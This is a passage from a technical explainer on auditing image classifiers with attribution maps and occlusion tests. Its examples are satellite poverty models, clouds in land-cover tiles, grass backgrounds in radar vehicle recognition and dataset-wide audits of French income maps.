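The experts did hardly better than chance, partly because they avoided the extreme classes. They did have some information, since their MCC for separating the two richest classes from the other three was 0.24. But they had no training on the survey's labels, which would have shown them where the boundaries between classes lay, and their images covered only a small part of the area covered by the network's. Sarmadi and colleagues suggest in the follow-up that the network has learned features that the experts don't know of or can't measure properly. That may be true, but the network's training and wider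 coverage could account for some of the gap.

The 13 chosen features weren't a reliable guide either. When the researchers removed the least useful ones step by step, the logistic regression's accuracy rose until only three were left. Building density and greenery were the most useful. None of the 13 measures water directly, so the test can't show whether a water feature would have helped.

These results weaken the case against the ocean map and the other maps whose highlights look wrong. If experienced fieldworkers can barely rate a site's wealth from a sharp image, they may also be poor at judging which regions are irrelevant to wealth. The results also weaken the verdict on the four mapping methods. An accurate map can still fail to convince anyone, because nobody knows what a correct explanation should look like.

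### Better maps or simpler models

Hall and colleagues had reviewed 32 papers on poverty prediction from satellite images before the Tanzanian experiments. Many described their methods well enough for others to repeat them, but few tried to interpret the finished model, and fewer still tried to explain why it rated one village as poorer than another. Hall and colleagues call a model interpretable if a person can see which parts of the input led to a prediction. An explanation also has to connect those parts to what researchers already know about poverty. By this standard, even a perfect attribution map of the ocean tile would be only an interpretation, because it would show which part of the sea raised the estimate but not why sea should be related to wealth.

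In *A perspective on the interpretability of poverty maps derived from Earth Observation*, Watmough, Brockington and colleagues (2025) go further and question the use of raw images. They argue that the resulting predictions appear highly accurate but are often flawed when examined in a particular place. They recommend adding interpretable features that relate to local conditions. The University of Edinburgh's summary of the paper, *Using Earth Observation and Machine Learning for poverty mapping*, includes road access, building materials and crop health among its examples. Ola Hall is an author of the review, the follow-up and this paper, so they aren't three independent assessments of the field.

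The Tanzanian results suggest this approach is less accurate. The best classifier built on interpretable features chose the right class 40% of the time, against 50% for the network. Some of that gap may be avoidable, because the researchers scored the features by hand from images that covered less ground. Hall and colleagues point to studies in which software detects and counts objects in the images, and a simpler model predicts poverty from the counts.

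A model based on building and road counts would show zero for both in the ocean tile, so anyone checking the inputs could see at once that the survey point was in the wrong place. The network instead turns the image into 1,280 numbers and a wealth estimate that may look ordinary.

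## Measuring whether clouds and radar backgrounds affect the prediction

Researchers have compared networks' outputs with and without clouds in satellite images, and with and without the bare ground around vehicles in radar images. Both strongly affect the predictions, though a person would call them uninformative, and they do so for different reasons. The networks in the cloud study were trained without cloudy images. The radar networks were trained on much the same ground that appears in the test images, and had learned to recognise vehicles partly by it.

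### The same place with and without clouds

*Explaining the Effects of Clouds on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Gawlikowski, Ebel and colleagues, 2022) uses two matched sets of Sentinel-2 tiles from around the world. One set has clear views, and the other has views of the same places from the same year and season, many of them heavily clouded. A difference in the network's output between two matching tiles therefore comes mainly from the clouds and their shadows, although a field can also change between the two dates. Each tile is 256 pixels (about 2.6 km) across, and its label is the most common of ten land cover types, such as forest, cropland or water.

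They trained five networks on clear tiles only, which is common in practice because most published collections leave clouds out. The networks' average accuracy was between 0.61 and 0.75 on the clear test tiles and between 0.26 and 0.32 on the cloudy ones. Confidence, the highest probability a network gives to any class, fell much less. For ResNet50, the network they examined most closely, confidence stayed high however much of the tile the clouds covered.

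The outputs otherwise gave little indication that a tile was cloudy. Gawlikowski and colleagues tried to separate cloudy tiles from clear ones using several measures of uncertainty, and even the best combination of network and measure worked in only about two thirds of cases. The result was similar when they counted only completely covered tiles as cloudy. Keeping cloudy tiles out of such a network therefore requires looking for clouds in the images themselves.

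### Hidden evidence and misleading evidence

A cloud can cause an error in two ways. It can hide the forest, which leaves the network with less evidence, or the network can treat the cloud or its shadow as evidence for the wrong class. Gawlikowski and colleagues used Grad-CAM to look for both effects in individual tiles.

| True class | Cloud cover | Prediction under cloud | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
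| Water | 77% | Urban | Clouds hide the water but leave a few buildings visible at the edge |
| Cropland | 19% | Water | A large cloud shadow looks like a dark, even surface |
| Grassland | 40% | Cropland | Small clouds and shadows make even ground look patchy |
| Forest | 87% | Cropland | Thin cloud evens out the forest, and a few structured patches of cloud look like fields |
| Savanna | 100% | Water | Thin cloud lowers the contrast, and dark water shows through |

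In the water tile, the problem is mostly that clouds hide the evidence. The network was 90% confident of water on the clear view but 86% confident of "urban" on the cloudy one, where the map for "urban" highlights the buildings. In the cropland and grassland tiles, the problem is misleading evidence, because the maps for the wrong class highlight the shadow in one and the clouds and shadows in the other.

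A third version of each tile would separate the two effects. In this version, neutral content would replace the clouds and shadows. If f is the probability of the wrong class, the total change splits into two parts:

```
f(cloudy) − f(clear)  =  [f(filled) − f(clear)]  +  [f(cloudy) − f(filled)]
                              hiding                    misleading
```

For example, the probability of water might be 0.05 on the clear cropland tile, 0.15 on the filled one and 0.90 on the cloudy one. Hiding the cropland would then account for 0.10 of the rise, and misleading evidence from the cloud for 0.75. Gawlikowski and colleagues didn't run this test, and its result would depend on the filling. A black patch can change a network's output by itself, so cropland from another clear tile would be fairer.

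Without that test, the best evidence that clouds mislead the network is which wrong class it predicts. ResNet50 correctly classified 76% of forest tiles in clear views but only 24% in cloudy ones, while the share it misclassified as cropland rose from 1% to 25%. It labelled 48% of the cloudy grassland tiles as cropland, twice as many as it got right. This fits the idea that scattered clouds look like a patchwork of fields. If clouds only hid evidence, the network might instead fall back on savanna, the most common class in its training data. The errors aren't proof, because a network can default to one class for any unfamiliar input.

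The comparison of maps across the whole test set is harder to interpret. On cloudy tiles, the typical Grad-CAM value fell for every class except water, while the highest values became more extreme. Gawlikowski and colleagues take this to mean that fewer pixels drive the prediction under cloud. But these maps, like the phone-ownership maps, were for the correct class, which the network usually didn't choose on cloudy tiles. A faint map for forest may therefore only reflect a low score for forest.

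### How grass came to identify a vehicle

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from the echoes of radio pulses, so it works at night and through cloud. MSTAR, a collection from the 1990s, contains aerial radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Each image shows a bright vehicle in the centre, a dark shadow behind it where the beam doesn't reach, and the surrounding ground, whose echoes radar engineers call clutter. Networks now correctly classify the vehicle in about 99% of the standard test images.

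The ground shouldn't help identify a vehicle, because any of the vehicles could stand on any field. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out that the scenes are all flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the plants affect the radar echo. The training and test images show similar scenes from different directions, with the radar looking down at 17 degrees in one set and 15 in the other. If each type of vehicle stood on its own patch of grass, the patch would identify the vehicle in both sets. This account is likely but undocumented, because the collection details that might explain the link aren't public.

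Li and colleagues compared the brightness of each vehicle with that of the ground around it. The BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier, is about 2.9 times as bright as its surroundings in the training images and about 3.0 times in the test images. For the ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft vehicle, the ratios are about 6.9 and 7.4. Ranked by this ratio, the ten vehicles are in the same order in both sets, apart from one tie, so the ratio is a good clue to the class.

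However, a ratio can differ because of the vehicle as well as the ground, and a vehicle that reflects more strongly is a legitimate clue. A later experiment in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) avoided this problem by setting the central 96 by 96 pixels of each image to zero, in both training and testing, which left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. Shaya then rescaled the brightness using only the visible pixels, so that the frame held no information about how bright the vehicle was. A network trained on these frames still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

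### Dividing a score among regions

This experiment shows that the ground contains enough information to identify many of the vehicles. A network trained on whole images might still use only the vehicle. To measure what such networks rely on, Li and colleagues used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

Here the players are the regions of the image. The payoff v(S) is the network's score for the true class when only the regions in the set S are visible and a baseline value replaces the rest. With n regions, the Shapley value of region i is

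```
φ(i) = Σ  [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]
       S without i
```

where |S| is the number of regions in S. The formula amounts to uncovering the regions one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the score rises when region i appears.

In a hypothetical image with two regions, the vehicle and the background, the score is 0 when both are covered, 5 when only the vehicle is visible, 3 when only the background is visible, and 10 when both are visible.

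| Order of uncovering | Vehicle adds | Background adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle first | 5 − 0 = 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Background first | 10 − 3 = 7 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Shapley value (average) | 6 | 4 |

The two values add up to 10, the full change in the score. Together, the regions change the score by 2 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value splits this extra 2 equally between them.

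Occlusion covers one part of a complete image, so it would measure only one row for each region, giving 7 for the vehicle and 5 for the background. It can badly understate the importance of both regions when either is enough by itself. If the vehicle alone gave 9, the background alone 9 and both together 10, covering either one would lower the result by only 1, and an occlusion map would make both look unimportant. Their Shapley values would be 5 each. MSTAR is somewhat like this, since Shaya's networks were right 98.5% of the time with little more than the vehicle visible and 73.3% with only the frame of ground.

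Li and colleagues had three regions, counting the shadow, so each image needed only eight versions. They covered regions with faint random noise instead of black. The shadow is already almost black, so blacking it out would have changed the image very little, whether or not the network used it.

### The background's share

Scores differ in scale between networks, so for each of eight networks, Li and colleagues divided each region's Shapley value by the sum of the three absolute values. They then repeated the training with the ground's brightness adjusted so that the ratio of vehicle to ground brightness was a random value between about 3.5 and 5, whatever the class. This removes the brightness clue but leaves the grass's texture intact. The last column shows the background's share after this change.

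| Network | Vehicle | Shadow | Background | Test accuracy | Background, brightness clue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 45% | 20% | 36% | 95.7% | 7% |
| AM-CNN | 53% | 20% | 27% | 97.2% | 11% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 41% | 28% | 31% | 92.8% | 24% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 38% | 29% | 33% | 93.1% | 24% |
| MVGGNet | 33% | 33% | 34% | 95.8% | 23% |
| ResNet34 | 35% | 26% | 39% | 95.8% | 37% |
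| ResNet50 | 36% | 26% | 38% | 98.0% | 36% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27% | 23% | 50% | 98.2% | 45% |

The background accounts for at least a quarter of the total in every network. The most accurate network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, depends on it most, so a good test score does not show that a network has learned to recognise vehicles.

The last column suggests that the networks use the ground in different ways. A-ConvNet, the smallest, relied mostly on brightness. The results for the ResNets and ConvNeXt-Tiny hardly changed, so these networks had probably learned the texture. Li and colleagues suggest that larger networks can memorise more texture, but size alone may not be the cause, because the networks also differ in design and the larger ones started with weights trained on ordinary photographs.

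For the four vehicles with the lowest brightness ratios, A-ConvNet's Shapley value for the vehicle was negative, meaning that uncovering the vehicle lowered the network's confidence in the right answer on average.

These shares depend on the baseline. None of the networks had trained on images with a region of noise, so part of each Shapley value may reflect a reaction to the noise. A share of 50% also doesn't mean that accuracy would halve without the background, because the shares divide up a score, while the prediction depends only on which class scores highest.

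### When a highlighted background is a correct report

Attribution maps had highlighted the ground years earlier. As Shaya recounts, Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to an MSTAR network in 2018 and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles, although it was right 97.6% of the time. Someone who trusted that accuracy and considered grass irrelevant could easily have dismissed the maps as noise from the method and missed the fault in the data.

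Accuracy drops when the background changes. Shaya tested this on ATRNet-STAR, a newer radar collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. The networks trained on two simple scenes. The table gives their accuracy on other images from those scenes and on images from the remaining three, which are more cluttered.

| Visible part of the image | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
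| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Everything outside the square | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In familiar scenes, the background helps slightly. In new scenes, a network given the whole image scores eight points lower than one given only the square, so it must be using the background, and the background misleads it. Most of the drop in accuracy from familiar to new scenes has other causes, since accuracy with the square alone also falls by 64 points. But the square is 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle's bounding box is only 45, so roughly two thirds of the "vehicle" image is still ground or shadow. The background may therefore account for more than eight points of the drop.

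Pretraining on more radar data didn't solve the problem. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It was no better than the original network on whole MSTAR images. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2%, compared with the original's 73.3%, apparently because it had become better at recognising the ground.

However, a highlighted background isn't enough to establish this kind of fault. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs, then trained networks to tell dogs from cats. The networks learned to use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on photographs marked in the same proportions and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Clark and colleagues also trained other networks on photographs where the watermark was equally common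 on both animals, or absent.

Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups of networks. The watermark's presence in the test photograph explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the marked area received, while what the network had learned about the watermark in training explained at most 3%. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector. The five methods don't include Grad-CAM, so the result doesn't directly undermine the MSTAR maps, but it does mean that a highlighted watermark looks the same whether or not the network uses it. This also weakens the best-known example, the source tag on horse photographs in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). Clark and colleagues used one of that paper's methods with the same settings, and it highlighted watermarks even for networks that had never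 trained on one. In both the radar and the watermark experiments, the evidence for whether a network uses the background or the watermark has to come from changes in accuracy, because the maps can't provide it.

Clark and colleagues also discuss features that a good network should use even though they have no connection with the label. Haze over a satellite tile is an easy way to see why. Say that roofs in one village have a brightness of 0.6 and roofs in a poorer village 0.4, but haze adds 0.3 to everything in the second village:

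| | Roof | Lake | Roof minus lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer village, clear air | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Poorer village, haze | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The poorer village looks richer if judged by its roofs alone. Subtracting the lake's pixel values corrects for the haze and puts the villages in the right order. The lake alone contains no information about wealth, but an accurate attribution map should still highlight it. This could explain why a lake was bright in the phone-ownership study even if lakes have no link to phones, although nobody seems to have tested it there.

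### Satellite datasets with similar faults

In a contest in 2017 and 2018, entrants had to tell ships from icebergs in small radar tiles from the Sentinel-1 satellites. Each tile came with its incidence angle, which describes the direction of the radar beam. In *Statoil / C-CORE Iceberg Classifier Competition*, the contestant mlampros (2018) found that tiles in the training and test sets with exactly the same angle also had the same label, although the angle should have had nothing to do with the answer. A plausible reason is that these tiles came from the same satellite scene.

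The competition winners, Austin and Wang (2018), used this pattern. Their *Winning solution to Kaggle’s ship vs Iceberg competition* reports a log loss of 0.18 for their best single network, 0.14 for a first combination of networks and 0.082 for the final system, which also grouped tiles with identical angles. Log loss is lower when a system assigns a higher probability to the right answer, and these figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.84, 0.87 and 0.92. Austin and Wang also made other changes, so the angle accounts for only part of the gain.

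An attribution map would not have shown this fault if the angle entered the system as a separate number, because there would have been no pixel to highlight. The angle also affects how bright open water appears in a radar image, so a network might have inferred the angle from the sea around the ship or iceberg. Austin and Wang mention a "possible background bias" in the images but give no measurement of it.

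Differences between sensors can cause similar problems. *Land Art as a Big-Data Climate Sensor* (2026) compares features of 1,428 satellite scenes with climate records. Controlling for month and sensor weakened the correlation between pixel variation and the water level in the northern part of the Great Salt Lake from −0.65 to −0.36. The correlation between a convolutional network feature and a carbon measurement fell from 0.77 to 0.37. Some of the lost correlation may have been real, because newer sensors replaced older ones as the climate changed, so controlling for the sensor also removes some of the effect of climate change.

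A sensor can leave traces all over an image, so a map may have no single region to highlight. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) shows how networks come to pick up such traces in ordinary photographs. The researchers gave each class of photograph its own level of JPEG compression and varied how consistently they applied it. The more closely compression matched the class, the more information about compression the networks' features contained. The features also contained more information about the camera that took the picture, although the researchers hadn't linked the camera to the class.

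The evidence on visible image faults in poverty models is weaker. *Enhancing the KidSat Model* (Ip, Lam et al., 2026) estimates the proportion of children in severe deprivation from Landsat images of African survey sites. The earlier version of the model used the first available image of each site, even if it was covered by clouds or had scan-line gaps (empty stripes left by a faulty scanner on Landsat 7). Ip and colleagues replaced or excluded about 15% of the images, and the average error fell from 0.2167 to 0.1980 on a scale from 0 to 1.

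They revised the survey variables used in training at the same time, and don't report the effect of the screening separately. The improvement also doesn't show that stripes predicted deprivation, since a stripe that merely hid houses would raise the error too. To test whether they did, someone could train a network on the pattern of missing pixels alone, as Shaya did with the position of the blank square in ATRNet-STAR images. Shaya's network was right 5.2% of the time, against 2.5% for guessing, so the position revealed very little. No published satellite study seems to have run such a test on empty borders or a provider's watermark.

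The way researchers divide their data can create the same fault even in clean images. *Rethinking HyperSpectral Image Classification (HSIC) Benchmark with Explainability (xAI)* (Dabo, Linardi and Paris, 2026) examines networks that classify airborne images with 100 or more spectral bands. The networks receive a small patch and name the land cover at its central pixel. Researchers usually pick the training and test pixels at random from one scene, so patches from the two sets overlap. With this method, five networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on Indian Pines, a scene of farmland. When the training and test pixels came from separate parts of the scene, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.65.

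They also blanked the centre of each patch and measured how much the probability of the correct class fell on average. Networks trained on separate areas consistently depended on the centre. This dependence was less clear with random selection, because a network could recognise a patch by surroundings it had already processed in training.

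## Counting highlights across every tile in five French cities

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that most studies using attribution maps to look for learned coincidences examine images one at a time and don't run a statistical test across the dataset. A single map can show that a strange highlight occurs, but showing that such highlights are rare takes hundreds or thousands of maps.

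### How many faults can a clean sample hide?

Suppose that a fraction p of all the maps are faulty, and someone views n maps chosen at random. The chance that none of them shows a fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the fault rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05      so      p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n
```

The phone-ownership study had 26,200 tiles. If 300 randomly chosen maps were all clean, up to 1% of the tiles could still be faulty, or about 260. With 30 clean maps, up to 9.5% could be faulty, or about 2,500 tiles, and with three, up to 63%.

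These figures assume that the viewer recognises every faulty map. If the viewer notices only half of them, the limit for 300 clean maps doubles to about 520 tiles.

How someone draws the sample matters too. Viewing all 20 tiles from each of 15 villages would also cover 300 maps, but one night-time image can spoil all of a village's tiles, so for that fault the sample provides only 15 independent checks. The limit would then be 18% of the 1,310 villages, or about 4,700 tiles.

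Hand-picked maps can't provide a limit, however many there are, because the formula requires maps drawn at random. Oughton and Mathur were right not to generalise from three maps to their whole dataset, but they could have used software to inspect the maps.

### Matching highlights to a land-use map

In *Interpretable socioeconomic status inference from aerial imagery through urban patterns* (2020), Abitbol and Karsai counted highlights across every tile in five French cities: Paris, Lyon, Marseille, Nice and Lille. They trained a separate network for each city to predict income class from aerial tiles 200 metres wide. The correlation between predicted and actual income ranged from 0.65 to 0.71 across the cities.

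Obadic, Levering and colleagues (2024) later reused the Paris data in *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* and described them in more detail. The data contain 18,446 tiles, each 1,000 pixels wide, and each pixel covers 20 cm of ground. The labels are average household incomes from 2015 tax returns, with extreme values capped, and the tiles fall into five income classes of equal size.

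A tile where nobody lives has no household income, so tiles of open water should be absent from these data. Any water in the tiles should be river, canal or coast near somebody's home. This makes the French networks a cleaner case than the Malawian one, where tiles of open lake could have a village's label.

Abitbol and Karsai drew Guided Grad-CAM maps and laid them over official land-use polygons, outlines that mark each piece of ground as dense housing, road, water and so on. For each land class they could then calculate an activation ratio:

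```
                     class's share of the map's total activation
activation ratio  =  -------------------------------------------
                     class's share of the tile's area
```

A ratio of 1 means that the class is as bright as the tile on average. If water covers 30% of a tile and has 12% of the activation, its ratio is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.4. A complete tile might look like this:

| Land class | Share of area | Share of activation | Ratio |
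|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 30% | 12% | 0.40 |
| Housing | 50% | 68% | 1.36 |
| Road | 10% | 15% | 1.50 |
| Park | 10% | 5% | 0.50 |

The ratio doesn't change if software multiplies the whole map by a constant, so faint and strong maps count equally. This avoids the rescaling problem that made the night-time tile hard to interpret. However, a map with almost no activation still produces ratios that look normal.

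Across the five cities, residential areas had a disproportionate share of the activation, and roads were active everywhere. Dense housing was more strongly activated near water or natural land. According to Obadic and colleagues' summary, residential areas could be active for either high or low income, depending on the city and area, while motorways and railways were consistently associated with lower income.

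Some types of land are more common in richer or poorer neighbourhoods, and a network could use that to predict income. Abitbol and Karsai concluded that their networks relied on other features instead of these correlations.

### How far the ratios can be trusted

Guided Grad-CAM fails the randomisation test, so some of these findings might also appear with untrained networks. Roofs, kerbs and road markings have many more edges per square metre than rivers. If the method mostly redraws edges, built-up land will have a ratio above 1 and water a ratio below 1 even before any training on income. The similar results for roads across five separately trained networks do little to rule this out, since roads have sharp edges in every city.

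Computing the same ratios for networks with random weights would show how much of each ratio comes from the attribution method. If water's ratio were 0.4 with the trained network but 0.2 with random ones, training would have doubled water's share of the brightness. The network would then probably have learned something about water, even though that ratio is well below 1.

Comparisons between income classes are on firmer ground, because only one of the two maps that Guided Grad-CAM multiplies depends much on the class. With G for the guided backpropagation map and L for the Grad-CAM map:

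```
map for high income  =  G × L(high)
map for low income   =  G × L(low)
```

For a single tile, the edges in G affect both maps almost equally, so a difference between the maps must come mostly from L. This makes the link between railways and low income harder to dismiss as a product of edge detection than the general brightness of roads is. The argument applies only when both maps are of the same tile, because the edges also differ if the low-income maps come from different neighbourhoods.

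The finding about dense housing near water has another possible explanation, because shares have to add up to 100%. Suppose housing covers 60% of two tiles and has an activation of 1 per unit of area in both. In the first tile, the other 40% is built-up land that is just as bright. In the second, it is water with an activation of 0.1:

```
beside built-up land:   housing's share = 60 / (60 + 40) = 100% × 0.60     ratio = 1.00
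beside water:           housing's share = 60 / (60 +  4) = 94%             ratio = 1.56
```

The housing is equally bright in both tiles, but its ratio rises by more than half because the water is dark. If the water was inside the tile, this effect could explain some or all of the finding. Ruling it out would require comparing the housing's raw activation in the two kinds of tile.

The network may also be using water when the highlight falls on buildings. A late filter that responds to waterfront buildings takes input from a wide window of pixels, and its activation may lie over the buildings. The polygons would then assign the highlight to housing.

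For similar reasons, low ratios are weak evidence that the networks ignored the surroundings. Parks and rivers are mostly smooth, and guided backpropagation tends to leave smooth surfaces dark even when a network relies on them.

The ratio also depends on how well the polygons fit the image. Suppose a canal 10 metres wide covers 5% of a tile and has no activation, while a 2-metre strip along the quay has 20% of the tile's activation. With an accurate polygon, the canal's ratio is 0. If the polygon is shifted 2 metres and includes the strip, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.05 = 4. An error of 2 metres is small for a land-use map, but it is ten pixels in these images.

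Finally, someone has to decide how to combine the tiles. Imagine two tiles with the same total activation:

| | Water's share of area | Water's share of activation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile with a pond | 1% | 5% | 5.0 |
| Tile with a wide river | 50% | 10% | 0.2 |
| Average of the two ratios | | | 2.6 |
| Ratio of the combined shares | 51% | 15% | 0.29 |

Water gets more than twice the share of highlights expected from its area when the ratios are averaged across tiles, but less than a third of that share when all tiles are combined. Both figures are correct, but the average gives every tile equal weight and is better for finding unusual tiles, while the combined figure gives every square metre equal weight. An audit should report both, along with the tiles that have the most extreme ratios.

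With a global map of water bodies, the same calculation would work for the 26,200 tiles from Malawi and Ethiopia. It would show whether the lake in the published attribution map was typical or rare, but it would miss the night-time tile because land-use maps have no class for images taken at night.

### Comparing two networks on the same images

In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) apply nearly the same idea to photographs. They use a segmentation model to outline named parts of each image, such as "eyes" or "water", and tabulate the average attribution in each outline. Dividing that average by the average for the whole image would give the activation ratio. They noticed that attribution maps tend to be brightest at the edges of segments, so they widened each outline by two pixels. On a satellite tile, this would count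 the bright rim of a lake as water.

Hinns and Martens argue that a score for one segment means little without a comparison, such as the score from another version of the network. One of their tests uses photographs of six activities. The training photographs show each activity in one typical setting, such as fishing with a water surface and climbing with a rock wall, while the test photographs have other settings. They trained one network on the biased training set and another with some of the test photographs mixed in, then compared the tables for climbing, diving and fishing.

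The second network's maps gave more importance to the person and generally less to rock, water and sea, but the person was the most important segment in only one of the six combinations of network and activity. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the second network's training also included random cropping and flipping. But an edge detector would give the same table for both networks, so the difference must come from the training.

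This could work well for the lake in Malawi. Someone could train a second network on a training set in which water tiles are equally common in all four bins of phone ownership. If the activation ratio of water on the same test tiles then dropped, the original network had probably learned to use water as a clue.

### Grouping similar maps

Land-use polygons and named segments can only help find patterns that somebody thought to check for. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* describes a way to find unexpected patterns. Software draws an attribution map for every image of a class and groups similar maps, and a person then looks at a few examples from each group.

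The method, spectral relevance analysis, estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix. In the simplest version, a table W holds the similarity of every pair of maps, D is a diagonal matrix with the row sums of W, and the software computes the eigenvalues of D − W. Take four maps, two of roads and two of lakes, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs:

```
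        road   road   lake   lake
road     0      1     0.1    0.1
road     1      0     0.1    0.1          eigenvalues of D − W:
lake    0.1    0.1     0      1              0,  0.4,  2.2,  2.2
lake    0.1    0.1     1      0
```

Perfectly separate groups would each produce an eigenvalue of zero. Here, two eigenvalues are small and the next is much larger, which indicates two groups.

Lapuschkin and colleagues, who developed the method, tried it on photographs labelled "horse". The classifier was an older type that isn't a neural network. They found four groups. The maps in one group highlighted the horse and rider, those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and those in the remaining two highlighted a source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. They then changed the images and confirmed that the classifier used the tag. Cutting out the tag weakened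 the prediction of "horse", and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". So Clark and colleagues' objection that maps highlight watermarks whether or not a network uses them doesn't apply to this finding.

A second finding, also from a neural network, is more like the lake example. Aeroplane photographs are usually wider than they are tall, so software had padded them into squares. The padding was mostly an even blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this. Changing the padding strongly affected the output, so in this case a featureless, apparently meaningless area did matter to the prediction.

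The method has a weakness that is more serious for satellite tiles than for photographs. Hinns and Martens point out that it compares maps pixel by pixel, so it groups them mainly by where the highlights are. The two separate groups for one source tag probably reflect this. Lakes can be anywhere in a tile. Three maps of four cells each show the problem:

```
lake, upper left:     [1 0; 0 0]
lake, lower right:    [0 0; 0 1]
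road, upper right:    [0 1; 0 0]
```

Each map is equally far from the other two, so the distances give no reason to pair the two lakes. A dataset with lakes in every position might produce dozens of small groups or none.

Faults that affect a whole tile, or always appear in the same place, should be much easier to find by clustering. Night-time tiles whose maps are bright all over would resemble one another, as would tiles with the same empty border. Clustering would therefore be a good way to look for more tiles like the faulty one in the phone-ownership study, while the activation ratio would be better for lakes. Both methods need a follow-up test on altered images.

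### Covering one kind of ground in every tile

Stomberg, Stone and colleagues (2022) found a way to do the altering across a whole dataset. In *Exploring Wilderness Characteristics Using Explainable Machine Learning in Satellite Imagery*, they trained a network to separate protected wild areas in Norway, Sweden and Finland from farmland and towns. Their dataset had 23,919 Sentinel-2 tiles, each about 2.6 km wide. The network scores each tile from 0 (shaped by people) to 1 (wild), and it classified 99.7% of the test tiles correctly.

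The network has two parts. The first converts the ten spectral bands at each pixel, along with information from surrounding pixels, into three numbers between −1 and 1. The second, much smaller part computes the score from the resulting three-channel image. The three numbers are each pixel's coordinates inside a cube, where pixels from any tile lie close together if the network represents them similarly. Land-cover data confirmed that forest, farmland and water occupy fairly distinct regions of the cube.

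Stomberg and colleagues then moved a small box, with sides of 0.1, through the cube. At each position they found all the pixels inside the box, in all 19,074 training tiles that the network had classified correctly, and set their three numbers to zero. For each tile they divided the change in score by the number of covered pixels, then averaged over the tiles:

```
δ = (score after covering − score before) / number of covered pixels
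sensitivity = −(average δ over tiles)
```

If covering 500 pixels lowers a score from 0.900 to 0.899, δ is −0.000002 and the sensitivity is +0.000002, so this kind of ground counts as wild. The published values are about this size. Once the researchers had a value for every well-populated box, they could colour any new tile by looking up its pixels.

This solves two problems with ordinary occlusion. A black patch is unfamiliar to most networks, but Stomberg and colleagues randomly set some of the three-number values to zero during training, so the second part of the network learned to treat zero as neutral. The values are also comparable between tiles, because they come from the whole training set. When they slid an 8-pixel square over the images instead, neighbouring tiles from one valley had visibly different sensitivity levels. The sliding square also needs 3,969 runs of the network per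 tile.

Water was mostly neutral. Near a hydroelectric power station in Sweden, neither the artificial reservoir nor a natural lake seemed to affect the classification. Stomberg and colleagues found that when a box's average change was close to zero, the individual changes usually were too, so strong effects in opposite directions were usually not cancelling each other out.

The test suggests that the network didn't use inland water to identify wild tiles. A simple explanation is that water is a poor clue to the class, since it covers 3.8% of the wild tiles in the training data and 5.0% of the others. Arable land is a better clue because it covers none of the wild tiles and 26.4% of the others. Nobody has checked whether labels and maps agree in this way for the lake in Malawi.

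The method also leaves an area grey where the training tiles had too few similar pixels, as it did with a river below the power station and leftover cloud shadows in Finland. An ordinary attribution map would have coloured these areas. A night-time tile might come out largely grey, which would be a more useful warning than widespread highlights, but the network could also group its dark pixels with familiar ones.

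Looking at whole regions revealed one systematic error that would be easy to miss in a handful of example maps. The network treated peat extraction sites as wild, although people have clearly altered them. This is probably because its training data had few or no such sites.

The method needs a network built for it, so it can't be used to audit an existing model such as the one for phone ownership. It also leaves out tiles that the network got wrong. This excluded only 49 training tiles here, but with a network that is right 44% of the time, it would exclude more than half of the data, including many of the tiles that most need an explanation. Because the box covers only one narrow range of values at a time, a lake spread over several boxes would never disappear completely.

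### Looking for a concept of water inside the network

Obadic and colleagues also looked inside the network, but used examples of each concept instead of covering pixels. They took aerial images that were more than 90% water and ran them through a network trained on the Paris incomes. A simple linear classifier then learned to separate the network's internal values for water from those for other kinds of land. The direction v that points from the others towards water stands for the concept. How much an output h responds to the concept is its rate of change in that direction:

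```
S = ∇h · v
```

A positive S means that making the network's internal values more like those of water would raise the predicted income. Computing S for every tile audits the whole dataset using only a set of example images, without land-use polygons for Paris.

They tested seven concepts in this way, including water, vegetation and three densities of housing. Vegetation was associated with high incomes, while medium-density housing and hard surfaces such as roads and car parks were associated with low to middle incomes. Vegetation also raised the predicted income most in tiles where income was already high. This seems to contradict Abitbol and Karsai's conclusion that the networks do not use such correlations. However, the two studies used different networks, and smooth vegetation may have been too dark on the Guided Grad-CAM maps to be noticed.

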